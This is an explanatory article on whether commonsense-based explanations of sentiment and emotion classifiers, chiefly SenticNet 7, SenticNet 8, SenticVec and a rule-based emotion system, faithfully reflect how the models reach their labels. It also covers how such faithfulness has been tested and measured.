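# Are commonsense explanations of sentiment and text classifiers faithful to what the model computes?

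## What it means for an explanation of a text classifier to be faithful

A text classifier assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of categories. Sentiment classifiers, for example, sort reviews, posts and messages into favourable and unfavourable ones. Some of these systems also give a reason for each label, and some take the reason from a store of commonsense knowledge. For example, the reason given for labelling a sentence negative might be that "murdered" is related to killing, and killing is related to fear. A reader may find this explanation sensible, but researchers call it faithful only if it reflects how the program arrived at the label.

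### What a sentiment classifier computes

Sentiment in the narrow sense is the polar orientation of an opinion (positive, neutral or negative), as *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (2026) defines it. To get from a sentence to one of these labels, a program has to turn words into numbers. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, describe one of the simplest learned versions. It counts how often each word of its vocabulary occurs in the sentence, multiplies each count by a weight, and squeezes the sum into a probability:

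score = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_V x_V

p(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Here x₁ is the count of the first vocabulary word, θ₁ is its weight, and V is the size of the vocabulary. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions fit a collection of labeled sentences. The procedure doesn't use the meanings of words, so a word gets a large positive weight if it appears mostly in positive reviews, whatever the reason.

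Neural classifiers replace the single weighted sum with many layers of weighted sums. *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification* (2026) uses two common set-ups. In one, an encoder, a network that turns a text into vectors, scored the statements "The sentiment is positive" and "The sentiment is negative" against each product review, and the higher-scoring statement became the label. In the other, the study prompted three large language models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) to answer with one word. On Turkish texts with three sentiment classes, *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?* (2026) found that models further trained on labelled examples did better than prompted language models.

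Anyone can see from the weighted sum which words counted for or against a label. A neural network has no such readable list, and explanation methods are meant to provide one.

### Where commonsense knowledge comes in

A knowledge graph stores facts as a network in which the nodes are concepts and the edges are named relations. The usual commonsense example is ConceptNet, which grew out of a crowdsourcing project called Open Mind Common Sense. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) describes a version with more than 21 million edges and 8 million nodes, about 1.5 million of them English. Each fact is a triple, such as (dog, HasA, tail), and there are 36 core relations, including Causes, UsedFor and PartOf. The facts come from volunteers, online games, dictionaries and older databases, and each has a weight. A node usually represents a word in all its senses, so "lead" has one node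 whatever it means in a given sentence. Edges can also form paths. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) describes a method for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The method searches for two-step paths, such as london PartOf england PartOf europe, and ranks them by their lowest edge weight.

Such knowledge can enter a classifier at three points, and a good deal hangs on which.

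A rule may compute the label directly from the stored knowledge. TextBlob, a Python tool used in *Network and Sentiment Analysis of Enron Emails* (2024), is a very simple example, although it stores word scores in a dictionary, not a graph. It averages the polarities of the words, multiplying by 1.3 for "very" and by −0.5 for a negation, so a word with polarity 0.8 drops to −0.4 after "not". A list of these steps describes the whole computation. SenticNet, a commonsense resource built for sentiment, supports richer rules.

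A neural network may instead receive the knowledge as extra input. Zhong, Wang and Miao (2019), in *Knowledge-Enriched Transformer for Emotion Detection in Textual Conversations*, built a system of this sort, for emotions such as happiness and anger. For each word t their program fetches the neighbouring concepts in ConceptNet, turns each neighbour into a vector c_k, and adds the vectors up:

c(t) = α₁c₁ + α₂c₂ + … + αₙcₙ

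The α's are attention weights, which set how much each neighbour counts in the sum. Each weight depends on how closely the neighbour fits the conversation and on its emotional intensity in a separate word list. The network joins c(t) to the word's own vector, and further layers turn the result into a label. In the system's accompanying illustration, "friends" brings in "socialize", "party" and "movie", which make happiness easier to infer.

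The added knowledge improved average performance at emotion detection on several collections of conversations. But the text itself also reaches the later layers, so the network may not have used the neighbours for a given sentence. The same doubt applies to *MENA* (2025), which runs a graph network over ConceptNet beside a fine-tuned language model, RoBERTa, and merges the two. It also applies to *Concept-Based Embeddings for Natural Language Processing* (2018), which feeds SenticNet's concepts into a neural sentiment classifier. SenticNet can therefore determine a label by rule or only influence a network's output, and an explanation that names SenticNet does not show which happened.

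Lastly, a system may use the knowledge to write the explanation. *Target-Augmented Shared Fusion-based Multimodal Sarcasm Explanation Generation* (2025) appends ConceptNet neighbours to a caption to explain its sarcasm. *Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations* (2021) uses background knowledge and produces both a selection of input words and a sentence of justification. In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (2019), a language model writes commonsense explanations for multiple-choice questions, which the answering model then takes as extra input, reaching 72% accuracy. None of these three systems labels sentiment, but the design can easily be applied to systems that do. Where the knowledge supplies only the wording, nothing connects the explanation to the label.

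### The forms an explanation can take

An attribution gives each input word a score for how much it contributed to the prediction. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, lists several ways to compute these scores. A program can delete or mask a word and record how the output changes, measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the word's vector, or fit a simple model that imitates the network near one input. Other explanations display attention weights, which are appealing because they are part of the computation. Some explanations trace a path through a knowledge graph, and others are free text, which is one or more sentences in ordinary language. Free text can be produced before, with, or after the prediction. An explanation is called post-hoc if a separate procedure produces it after the prediction.

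*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) orders forms of explanation by how abstract they are, using film-review sentiment as a running example. Highlighting can only mark words in the input, whereas a sentence can introduce ideas that the input lacks. According to the paper, more abstract forms are typically easier to understand but may reflect the model's behaviour less. Commonsense explanations are towards the more abstract, and so riskier, end of that scale, since their appeal is that they go beyond the words in the text.

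### A film by Spielberg

In an invented example, a classifier labels "A gripping film from Spielberg" positive because of the director's name, which appeared mostly in favourable reviews during training. A commonsense module then explains the label on the grounds that "gripping" is linked to excitement and excitement is pleasant.

Such cases occur in practice. When Wang and Culotta fitted the word-count classifier to sentences from film reviews, "spielberg" had a large positive weight, as did "enjoyable" and "masterpiece". The name "seagal", after an actor known for martial-arts films, had a larger absolute weight than "failure". Neural networks learn similar associations. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) finds that "Spielberg" is aligned with genuine words of praise in a fine-tuned RoBERTa.

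The label in the invented example is correct, since the reviewer liked the film, and the cited fact is roughly true, since gripping things do excite people. The explanation is also plausible, and most readers would readily accept it. But it isn't faithful, because the classifier relied on the director's name. Readers couldn't tell this from the label or the explanation. The same classifier might wrongly call "A dull film from Spielberg" positive.

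An explanation can also be faithful when the reason it gives is unconvincing or rests on a dubious claim. "Positive, because it is by Spielberg" would be faithful if the classifier relied on his name, though most people would think it a poor reason. A rule-based system with a bad entry that links "gripping" to fear, and fear to a negative label, would mislabel the review, but its explanation would still describe exactly what it computed.

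### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) adopted the definitions of plausibility and faithfulness now in general use from earlier work and insisted on keeping the two separate. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process or, more neutrally, the process that produced the output. Neither definition is specific to sentiment. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. The paper's example is a text generator that is trained on human-written explanations and used alongside a classifier. The generator learns what people tend to write, which does not guarantee that its explanations reflect how the classifier reached its output. The same is largely true of the commonsense module in the Spielberg case.

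They think the confusion is dangerous. A judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, may assume the explanation describes how the model actually reached its prediction. In that setting, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome.

Several rules for testing follow from this distinction. People's opinions of an explanation cannot count as evidence of faithfulness, because anyone able to judge whether it matches the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Tests also should not use human-provided correct answers, because these shift the focus to what the model should have done, and a wrong prediction needs explaining as much as a right one. Explanations that come from a transparent design still need testing too. Attention weights were regarded as a built-in explanation until several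 studies cast doubt on that view.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the predictions with better-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflected how the model made its predictions. Sun therefore treats utility, or whether an explanation helps someone reach a goal, as a separate quality.

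*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) notes that hallucination researchers often use "faithful" in a different sense, to mean that an output agrees with the user's input. The explanation about "gripping" meets this definition because the word appears in the review.

### Three assumptions behind the tests

Researchers cannot directly compare an explanation with a neural network's "true reasoning process", so they have used indirect tests. Jacovi and Goldberg trace these tests to three of the field's working assumptions, which they report but do not defend.

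The *model assumption* holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. If so, a method is unfaithful if it explains two models differently although they make the same decisions, and an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to a different decision from the model's own. We can check the second condition by running the explanation, if it is something like a list of rules, or by asking people to guess the model's output from the input and the explanation. The assumption is false for a single review, because a classifier that relies on "gripping" and one that relies on "Spielberg" agree about our example. It is safer over all possible sentences, since the two classifiers would disagree about the dull Spielberg film, but two programs can still compute the same function by different steps.

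Under the *prediction assumption*, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. Similarity is harder to define for text than for images, because an image can change imperceptibly, while even the smallest change to a sentence alters a word or character.

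The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. This assumption justifies attributions and suggests an experiment in which we erase the words that supposedly matter and see whether the prediction changes. Erasing "Spielberg" should change it in our example, and later work measures the effects of such deletions. Independence is a strong assumption for language, where "not" can reverse the meaning of the word after it, and Jacovi and Goldberg explicitly do not endorse the linearity assumption.

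These tests are much better at showing that an explanation is unfaithful than at showing that it is faithful. A module that looks up the strongest ConceptNet path from "gripping" to some emotion, without using the classifier at all, would pass both consistency checks, because it gives the same path for any two models and nearly the same path for similar sentences. It would fail a check that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes from earlier work by Adebayo and colleagues. Under that check, if a method's output stays the same after someone randomises the model's weights, the method explains nothing about the model.

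### A matter of degree, and of what the explanation claims

Most studies that rely on the three assumptions use them to produce a counterexample and conclude that a method is not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this unproductive because every method will fail a strict yes-or-no standard. An explanation is an approximation, so it loses information and must differ from the model on some inputs. This argument is persuasive for a short explanation of a large network, but less so for something like TextBlob, where one can list every step.

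They propose asking how faithful a method is, and in which cases. They conjecture that the answer may differ between models and tasks, so a method could fail on question answering and still be faithful enough on film-review sentiment. Though only a conjecture, this is a reason for care in applying any result from one task to another. The answer may also differ between inputs, so that the same module, attached to the same classifier, is faithful for one review and unfaithful for another. If our classifier is given "A gripping film" with no director named, it has to rely on the remaining words, so the explanation about "gripping" may now be right.

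*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a way to measure how faithful an explanation is. A faithful explanation of one answer should help an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions, so the measure is the observer's accuracy with the explanation minus their accuracy without it. An observer who believed the explanation about "gripping" would wrongly expect the model to label the dull Spielberg film negative.

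Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three standard measures of faithfulness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They trace the conflict to ambiguity in the explanations. Highlighting "gripping" may mean that the prediction depends on the word, or that the word is enough to support it. If a classifier would call the review positive with either "gripping" or "Spielberg" alone, then "gripping" is enough, but the prediction does not depend on it. We cannot judge whether the highlight is accurate until someone specifies which claim it makes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, had already called the bare requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete" for a related reason. People read more into an explanation than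 its literal content, so they can infer the wrong behaviour from a causally accurate account.

Shanklin and colleagues confine their argument to attributions and selected words, but it seems to apply even more strongly to graph paths. A reader shown the path (gripping, Causes, excitement) could take it to mean that the word affected the label, that the linked concept did, or that the model reasoned from one to the other through the relation Causes. In the emotion classifier of Zhong and colleagues, the word and the concept can both affect the label, but the relation cannot, because the program keeps the neighbouring concepts and their confidence scores and discards the relations' names.

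## What SenticNet computes and what it reports as its reason

Erik Cambria and various collaborators have published successive versions of SenticNet since 2010. Recent versions are presented as letting a reader trace each label from the words of the sentence, through a few basic concepts called primitives, to the emotions that make the sentence positive or negative. If the label is computed this way, the explanation is faithful by construction. The published designs show that SenticNet 7 (2022) comes fairly close to working this way, but SenticNet 8 (2024) doesn't, because a neural network computes the label.

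### From "murdered" to a negative label

Cambria, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *SenticNet 7*, introduce their system with the sentence "Roberta murdered Elmo". Most statistical classifiers, they write, would call it negative simply because "murdered" usually occurs in negative sentences. SenticNet 7 instead has a definition for the word, and each definition leads to a more basic one:

- "murdered" becomes MURDER, which means KILL(PERSON)
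- KILL means DEACTIVATE(LIFE)
- DEACTIVATE means TERMINATE(PROCESS)
- TERMINATE means a change from existing to not existing

The words in capitals are the primitives. They form four levels, from MURDER at level 3 down to TERMINATE at level 0. With the names filled in, the sentence becomes "Roberta TERMINATE(Elmo.LIFE.PROCESS)", which means that Roberta ends the process that is Elmo's life.

The system then goes from TERMINATE to the emotions attached to it, which are fear and anger for the agent, here Roberta, and sadness for the person affected, here Elmo. These come from the Hourglass of Emotions, a scheme of 24 emotions. The scheme has four dimensions with six levels each, according to socius-org's *SenticNet*, which documents the resource for users of a collection of sentiment dictionaries. Sadness belongs to introspection, anger to temper and fear to sensitivity, and all three are on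 the negative side of their dimensions.

The worked example therefore ends with negative values for both Roberta and Elmo, so the sentence as a whole is negative. The example doesn't show what happens when the two values differ, as they might in "Roberta outplayed Elmo", where only Roberta has reason to be pleased.

### The stored label

To save time, SenticNet 7 doesn't go through all these steps whenever it labels a sentence. It stores the polarity with the upper-level primitive, in the form MURDER := NEGATIVE. It can then label our sentence by replacing "murdered" with MURDER and reading off the stored value. Cambria and colleagues say the system can always unfold the reasoning behind a stored value, and they base their claim of full interpretability on this.

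The chain from MURDER to TERMINATE to fear explains why the entry for MURDER is negative, provided that the entry really came from the definitions. It only indirectly describes the labelling of this sentence. Similarly, a pupil who looks up seven times eight in a multiplication table can show that seven eights add up to 56. The addition explains the entry in the table, but the pupil did no adding to get the answer.

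Usually the difference is harmless, but it would matter if the stored values and the definitions disagreed. If a maintainer changed the emotions attached to TERMINATE and forgot to recompute the entries above it, the label for "Roberta murdered Elmo" would stay the same, but the unfolded reasoning would lead to a different one. An easy way to check is to compute the polarity of every primitive from its definition and compare it with the stored value. If the two always agree, the chain is nearly as good an account as the list of steps for TextBlob, the word-scoring tool from the previous section.

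The chain still leaves out a few operations. The relevant expressions must first be found in the text, and *Sentic Parser* describes a graph-based technique for this that picks out the concepts that carry sentiment and generalises them into primitives. SenticNet 7 also relies on linguistic patterns alongside its graph, though the sentence in the Roberta example is too simple to need them. Finally, each label has a confidence score between 0 and 100%, which comes from a separate calculation over what the paper calls sentic paths. The unfolded definitions don't show how that score was calculated.

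### How the words came to be grouped

The step from word to primitive is trivial for "murdered". It is less trivial for "help buddy", "assist pal" and "stand up for homeboy", all of which SenticNet 7 reduces to SUPPORT(FRIEND) and so labels positive. A program, not a person, grouped the interchangeable words using a neural network. Everything the explanation later presents as definition is based on those groups.

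Cambria and colleagues took two-word concepts from ConceptNet, either a verb with a noun or an adjective with a noun, along with a sample sentence for each. In each case they made one word the target and treated the rest as its context. XLNet, a neural language model that they had trained further on a large collection of web pages, supplied vectors for the words and the contexts. To find substitutes for a target word p in a context c, the program gives every candidate word w a score:

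score(w) = cos(w, p) · cos(w, c) · cos(XLNet(c, w), XLNet(c, p))

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction. A candidate scores higher if it resembles the target, suits the context, and changes the vector of the whole sentence little when it replaces the target. Because the three numbers are multiplied, two high ones can't make up for a very low one. With made-up values, a word that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 gets 0.243 and loses to a word that scores 0.7 on all three, which gets 0.343. The highest-scoring candidates with the same part of speech as the target become its substitutes.

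The paper acknowledges that this procedure has a flaw for sentiment, because opposites occur in the same contexts. One can accept a job or reject it, so "accept" and "reject" look like good substitutes for each other. A further program therefore compares concepts by their links to 24 emotion nodes in ConceptNet. It takes several standard measures of how closely two nodes are connected, such as the number of neighbours they share, rescales each to run from 0 to 1, and computes their weighted sum. A search algorithm looks for the weights that best predict which nodes belong together. Each group of words is then named after its most representative member and paired with an opposite, such as ACCEPT with REJECT and SUPPORT with OBSTRUCT.

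None of this appears in an explanation. The explanation for "assist pal" starts with SUPPORT(FRIEND) and goes on to the emotions. It does not include similarity scores or whether "assist" nearly ended up in another group.

This weakens the paper's claim to interpretability, which it bases on the process of turning words into primitives being "fully transparent". The process is transparent in the sense that anyone can look up the group that contains "assist". But "assist" was put in that group because of a product of cosines between vectors from a large neural network, and those vectors are no easier to interpret than any other neural network's.

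The omission matters to someone who wants to repair the resource, but much less to someone who only wants to know what produced a label. Suppose the emotional comparison had failed and "reject" had stayed in the ACCEPT group. SenticNet 7 would then label "She rejected the offer" positive, and the explanation would run from "rejected" to ACCEPT to something pleasant. It would be a faithful account of a bad label, much like the one from the faulty entry for "gripping" imagined earlier. A reader would spot the mistake at once but wouldn't know how "reject" got into the wrong group.

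According to a summary by socius-org, SenticNet 7, which has 300,000 entries, had the highest accuracy of 21 sentiment dictionaries on each of ten collections of texts. Its accuracy ranged from 77.04% to 90.08%. The comparison left out neutral texts. It measured agreement with human labels, so it does not show whether the unfolded chains match the computation.

### In SenticNet 8 a neural network assigns the label

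*SenticNet 8* (Cambria, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-stage process. A syntactic stage reduces "bought" to "buy". A semantic stage replaces words such as "purchase" and "pay for" with the primitive BUY(x). A pragmatic stage then represents BUY as an exchange of ownership, in which one person starts with money and the other with x, and each ends up with what the other had.

The semantic stage produces the sentiment label. Its equations describe a neural classifier whose input has had some words changed, although the description above sounds like a system that reasons from meanings to sentiment.

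1. An encoder processes the original sentence. An attention module gives each word a weight, and the program keeps the words with the largest weights.
2. For each of these words, the program fetches candidate primitives from SenticNet 7 and measures how far their vectors are, on average, from the word's own. It selects the words with the greatest average distance, on the theory that their meanings vary most with context.
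3. A substitution module picks the candidate that best fits each selected word in this sentence, and the program puts it in the word's place.
4. The rewritten sentence goes through the encoder and the attention module, which boil it down to a single vector q. Two more layers turn q into a probability for each label:

h = ReLU(FNN₁(q))

p(label) = softmax(FNN₂(h))

Each FNN is a layer of weighted sums. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and softmax converts the final scores into probabilities that add up to 1. "Roberta murdered Elmo" might reach the fourth step as "Roberta MURDER Elmo".

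The substitution module has been through two kinds of training. It first learned to choose primitives that preserve the meaning of the original word. Then the researchers adjusted it to help with sentiment. For each selected word, the program tries out several candidate primitives in the sentence and records P, the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. It then calculates a weight for the candidate:

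θ = β · P²

β is a constant, and θ determines how strongly training pushes the module towards that candidate. If KILL brings the correct label to a probability of 0.9 and some other primitive only brings it to 0.6, their weights are 0.81β and 0.36β. The push towards KILL is more than twice as strong.

This reward improves the explanation in one respect, because the module learns to choose primitives that affect the prediction. But the module also no longer chooses purely by meaning. For example, if the candidates for "long" include a neutral primitive for duration and a negative one for boredom, the reward favours boredom whenever a tweet about a long flight is a complaint, even if the writer only meant that the flight took eleven hours. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* gives the usual argument for neurosymbolic systems, that their decisions can be traced to "interpretable, well-defined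 concepts".

The argument of *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) holds only if the concepts keep their definitions, which this reward does not ensure.

### Why the primitives do not fix the label

The primitives in SenticNet 8 are part of the computation. The classifier receives the rewritten sentence, so replacing "murdered" with KILL changes the network's input, and a different primitive could produce a different label. SenticNet 8 is better in this respect than a module that attaches a ConceptNet fact to a finished prediction.

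However, the classifier receives only the name of the primitive, as one more word in the sentence. The equations for the label have no term for the primitive's stored polarity, the definition of KILL as DEACTIVATE(LIFE), the emotions attached to TERMINATE, or the ownership diagrams that the researchers draw up by hand for the pragmatic stage. Whatever the classifier does with KILL, it learned from labelled tweets. According to the published equations, deleting the whole chain from KILL to fear to "negative" would not change the trained classifier's labels.

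The classifier also receives the other words of the sentence. In "A gripping film from Spielberg", the program may well replace "gripping" with a primitive, but it's unlikely to have one for a director's name, so "Spielberg" would reach the classifier unchanged. If the classifier relied on the name, an explanation that cited the primitive for "gripping" would again be unfaithful.

The label and the primitive can even conflict. Suppose someone tweets "She killed it last night" about a singer, and the program replaces "killed" with KILL. The classifier was trained on over a million tweets and may correctly label this one positive, although SenticNet derives a negative value from KILL. The paper has no rule for what the explanation should be then. The substitution module uses context, so it might choose a better primitive, but this isn't guaranteed. SenticNet 8 may therefore label the tweet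 correctly without having an explanation that matches, while a plain look-up of KILL in the style of SenticNet 7 would label it incorrectly but accurately explain why.

Using the attention weights as part of the explanation also has problems. Some researchers doubt that such weights can explain predictions. Even if they can, SenticNet 8 selects words using weights from its first pass, over the original sentence, and produces the label in its second pass, over the rewritten one. The choice of words to replace also depends on how varied their meanings are, so an influential word with one clear meaning, such as "horrible", may stay unchanged and never appear among the primitives.

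In SenticNet 8, a list of the substituted primitives accurately records how the program rewrote the sentence, but not how the network got from the rewritten sentence to the label. The primitives would determine the label only if the final step had no access to the rest of the sentence. A 2026 emotion classifier by Xing and Cambria attempts something like this.

### Accuracy on 359 tweets

Cambria and colleagues trained SenticNet 8 on about 1.44 million tweets and tested it on 359, of which 182 were positive and 177 negative. It labelled 88.80% of them correctly, compared with 85.51% for ChatGPT, 85.07% for RoBERTa, 82.54% for a simple classifier based on word counts, and 79.41% for one based on averaged word vectors.

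The lead of about 12 tweets over ChatGPT and 13 over RoBERTa is small for a test of 359 tweets, where each of these percentages has a margin of error of three to four points. The version of ChatGPT tested is now long out of date, and the comparison was a little unfair because the researchers asked it for a guess that did "not have to be correct" and offered "neutral" as an answer, although the test set had no neutral tweets. They call the small test set a crucial limitation and explain that they had to enter the questions by hand.

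The classifier based on word counts has no commonsense knowledge, yet it got more than four in five tweets right. Most of the tweets evidently don't require anything like the reasoning from murder to fear, so a high score is poor evidence that such reasoning took place.

Running SenticNet 8 with the substitution step switched off would be more informative. If accuracy fell, the primitives would at least be contributing something on average. The published results don't include this comparison, and a comparison with RoBERTa can't replace it because RoBERTa's classifier is built differently. Testing the explanations themselves would require another experiment that swaps a primitive for its opposite and checks whether the label changes to match. Other researchers have run similar tests by corrupting knowledge graphs to see whether predictions change. The SenticNet 8 paper reports only accuracy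 and average recall (the share of each class that the system finds, averaged over the classes), so it doesn't test faithfulness.

### The grounds for "interpretable, trustworthy and explainable"

The papers on both versions give almost identical reasons for these three words. They call SenticNet interpretable because the process that turns words into primitives is transparent, trustworthy because its labels come with a confidence score, and explainable because it links its labels to emotions and to the concepts in the text that convey them.

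The transparency of the primitives counts in favour of SenticNet 7, though the reservation about how the groups arose still applies. It counts less for SenticNet 8, because a neural module makes the choice anew for each sentence and the primitives are only part of the input.

A confidence score gives little reason to trust a system. The word-count classifier of the previous section also produces a probability, and so does practically every neural classifier, including ones that rely on directors' names. A score helps if it is well calibrated, so that labels with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. The SenticNet 8 results don't include a calibration check.

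The link to emotions is the most relevant to faithfulness, but it only shows that an explanation exists. In SenticNet 7, the stored polarity comes from the emotions, so the link is some evidence that the explanation is faithful. In SenticNet 8, the equations don't use the emotions, and the same link could be attached to any other classifier's output.

The terms "interpretable" and "explainable" also may not have fixed meanings here. SenticNet's business website calls the system interpretable because of its link to emotions and explainable because its process is transparent, which is the reverse of how the papers use the terms. Cambria and colleagues say ChatGPT isn't interpretable because we can't see its inner workings, such as how it associates cause and effect. By that standard, the encoder inside SenticNet 8 isn't interpretable either.

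### SenticVec

In the same year, some of the same researchers built a sentiment resource without primitives. *SenticVec* (Zhang, Mao and Cambria, 2024) gives each of 388,158 words and other tokens 19 scores between −1 and 1, each from a different collection of labelled texts, such as tweets, film reviews or financial news. The idea is that people in different settings disagree about how positive or negative a word is, and a single score would hide this.

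To get the scores, they trained a small attention-based classifier on each collection. A word's score in one sentence is

s = (a − a_min) / (a_max − a_min) · y

where a is the word's attention weight, a_min and a_max are the smallest and largest weights in the sentence, and y is the sentence's true label, +1 for positive and −1 for negative. The program then averages the scores over all the sentences in which the word occurs. The researchers left out sentences with "not" or "never" and set the scores of those words to −1 by hand.

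Suppose that in "A gripping film from Spielberg" the largest attention weight is 0.50, for "Spielberg", and the smallest is 0.05, for "a". "Spielberg" then gets a score of 1 from this sentence, and "gripping", with a weight of 0.32, gets 0.6. A name that attracts attention mainly in favourable reviews will therefore be listed in the resource as strongly positive. The formula also uses the true label rather than the classifier's prediction, so a word can get a positive score from a sentence that the classifier called negative. The scores are therefore not quite a record of what each word contributed to the predictions.

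A second network computes the label from these scores and each word's part of speech. It has only 26,102 parameters, compared with about 125 million in RoBERTa, but does nearly as well. On the same 359 tweets it scored 84.52% to RoBERTa's 86.07%, and on product and other reviews 89.20% to 90.02%. Trained on tweets and tested on other kinds of text, it beat RoBERTa by about four points on average. Zhang and colleagues evaluate accuracy and F1, another measure of correct labelling, but not whether the word scores explain the network's decisions.

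SenticVec's name can also mislead readers about its contents. The 2022 paper contrasted SenticNet with classifiers that label a sentence negative because "murdered" tends to occur in negative sentences. SenticVec's scores for "murdered" come from the same kind of regularity, processed through attention, so an explanation that presented them as commonsense knowledge about murder would misdescribe them.

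### How the wider field tests symbolic explanations

SenticNet's reliance on accuracy is fairly typical. *Symbols and Neurons*, a review by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in July 2026, covers 273 studies from January 2017 to June 2025 that use symbols such as rules, programs or knowledge graphs to explain or constrain neural networks. Many of the studies concern images, medicine, robotics and other areas outside language, so the findings apply to sentiment classifiers only by extension.

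Of the 273 studies, 79 extract a symbolic explanation from a network after training, 71 use symbolic knowledge to guide the training, and 123 build symbolic steps into the system itself. The last group has grown quickly since 2020. These systems are attractive because their symbolic steps are part of the computation and can therefore serve as the explanation. In SenticNet 8, this is true of the substitution of primitives, but not of the definitions and emotions behind them.

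Stan and colleagues found that the studies evaluate their explanations in many ways, which makes them hard to compare, and that few involve human participants. They also argue that an explanation made of symbols isn't necessarily easy to understand, because that depends on its length, its layout and whether the names in it mean anything to the reader. They warn that gaps and biases in a knowledge graph carry over into explanations drawn from it, and that explanations in ordinary language may be plausible without being faithful.

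Their main recommendation is that researchers report measures of faithfulness alongside accuracy, but they list measuring causal faithfulness on a large scale among the field's open problems.

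## Classifiers that compute the label from the explanation alone

SenticNet 8 puts primitives into a sentence, but its neural network also reads the other words, so the label can depend on something that the explanation leaves out. A two-stage design prevents this. One program turns the text into an explanation, and another computes the label from the explanation without access to the text:

explanation = g(text)

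label = r(explanation)

Because r receives only the explanation, two texts with the same explanation must get the same label, and no experiment is needed to confirm this. Suppose g reduces "A gripping film from Spielberg" to "gripping". Swapping the director's name for another can then change the label only if it changes the explanation.

The guarantee concerns r, so its value depends on how much of the classifier's computation r performs. For example, a neural network could read a review and write either "the reviewer is pleased" or "the reviewer is displeased", and r could turn these sentences into "positive" and "negative". The label would then depend only on the explanation, but the explanation would just restate the label without showing what led the network to it.

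### A script with twelve slots

*Faithful by Definition* (Xing and Cambria, 2026) applies the design to emotions such as fear and anger. Its texts are crowd-sourced, first-person descriptions of events, not reviews, so its results can apply to sentiment classifiers only by analogy. The program g is a parser, a neural network trained to turn each description into a short script with twelve slots, each for one type of content. The program r is a fixed list of rules that assigns an emotion to the script.

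The scripts use the vocabulary of Natural Semantic Metalanguage, a linguistic theory associated with Anna Wierzbicka, which holds that a few dozen simple words can express every other meaning in any language. *A Survey on Semantic Processing Techniques* (2023) lists 64 of these words, called semantic primes, and describes them as impossible to define in simpler words. A paraphrase built from primes is called an explication. In *Defining emotion concepts* (1992), Wierzbicka explicated emotion words, including "anger" and "sadness", as small scenarios of thoughts, wants and feelings, using primes such as GOOD, BAD, HAPPEN and WANT. Experts sometimes need weeks or months to write a good explication, according to *Towards Universal Semantics with Large Language Models* (2025). Xing and Cambria transcribed their rules from published definitions, so their vocabulary and rules don't come from a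 neural network, unlike the word groups behind SenticNet's primitives.

An invented example shows how such a system works. Someone writes "A man followed me home last night", and the parser fills some of the slots like this:

- someone did something
- because of this, something bad can happen to me
- I don't want this to happen

The rules form a decision list, which means that the program tries them in order and stops at the first one that fits. Three made-up rules might be:

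1. If someone did something bad to me, and I want to do something bad to this person, the label is anger.
2. If something bad happened to me, and I can't do anything about it, the label is sadness.
3. If something bad can happen to me, and I don't want this to happen, the label is fear.

The script doesn't meet the conditions for anger or sadness, so the label is fear. A reader can change a line and determine the new label with certainty by working through the rules by hand. Strictly, the explanation of "fear" includes the failure of the earlier rules, because a script that also met the conditions for anger would have been labeled anger.

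### One right answer in three

On texts held out from training, the system had an accuracy of 0.33 and a selective accuracy of 0.48. Selective accuracy excludes the texts on which the system abstains, so more than half of the labels it gave were wrong. These figures aren't comparable with SenticNet 8's accuracy, because SenticNet 8 only had to choose between positive and negative.

Xing and Cambria describe the held-out set as small, and the benchmark site Wizwand gives its size as 36 items in its entry for their paper. The published figures of 0.33 and 0.48 fit that size if the system labelled 25 texts, got 12 right and abstained on the other 11, since 12/36 is 0.33 and 12/25 is 0.48. But Wizwand also lists an unexplained "routed count" of 28. If that were the number of texts labelled, no whole number of correct labels would round to 0.48, so this reconstruction is uncertain.

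With 36 texts, the 95% margin of error on the accuracy is

1.96 · √(0.33 · 0.67 / 36) ≈ 0.15

The system's true accuracy on such texts could therefore be from about 18% to 49%. The margin of error for the selective accuracy is about 20 percentage points, assuming 25 texts.

With only 36 texts, the result is compatible with no loss of accuracy and with a very large one. It therefore gives little support to the claim that the system loses only an "insignificant" amount of accuracy compared with a black-box model, which labels the text directly and gives no view of its workings. Suppose the black box got 20 of the 36 texts right, or 56%, against 12 for the rules. If we treat the two scores as coming from separate samples, even that gap would fall just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% threshold. A test that compares the two systems text by text could be more sensitive, but it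 would still be limited to 36 texts. An 80% chance of detecting a ten-point loss would require roughly 370 texts for each system.

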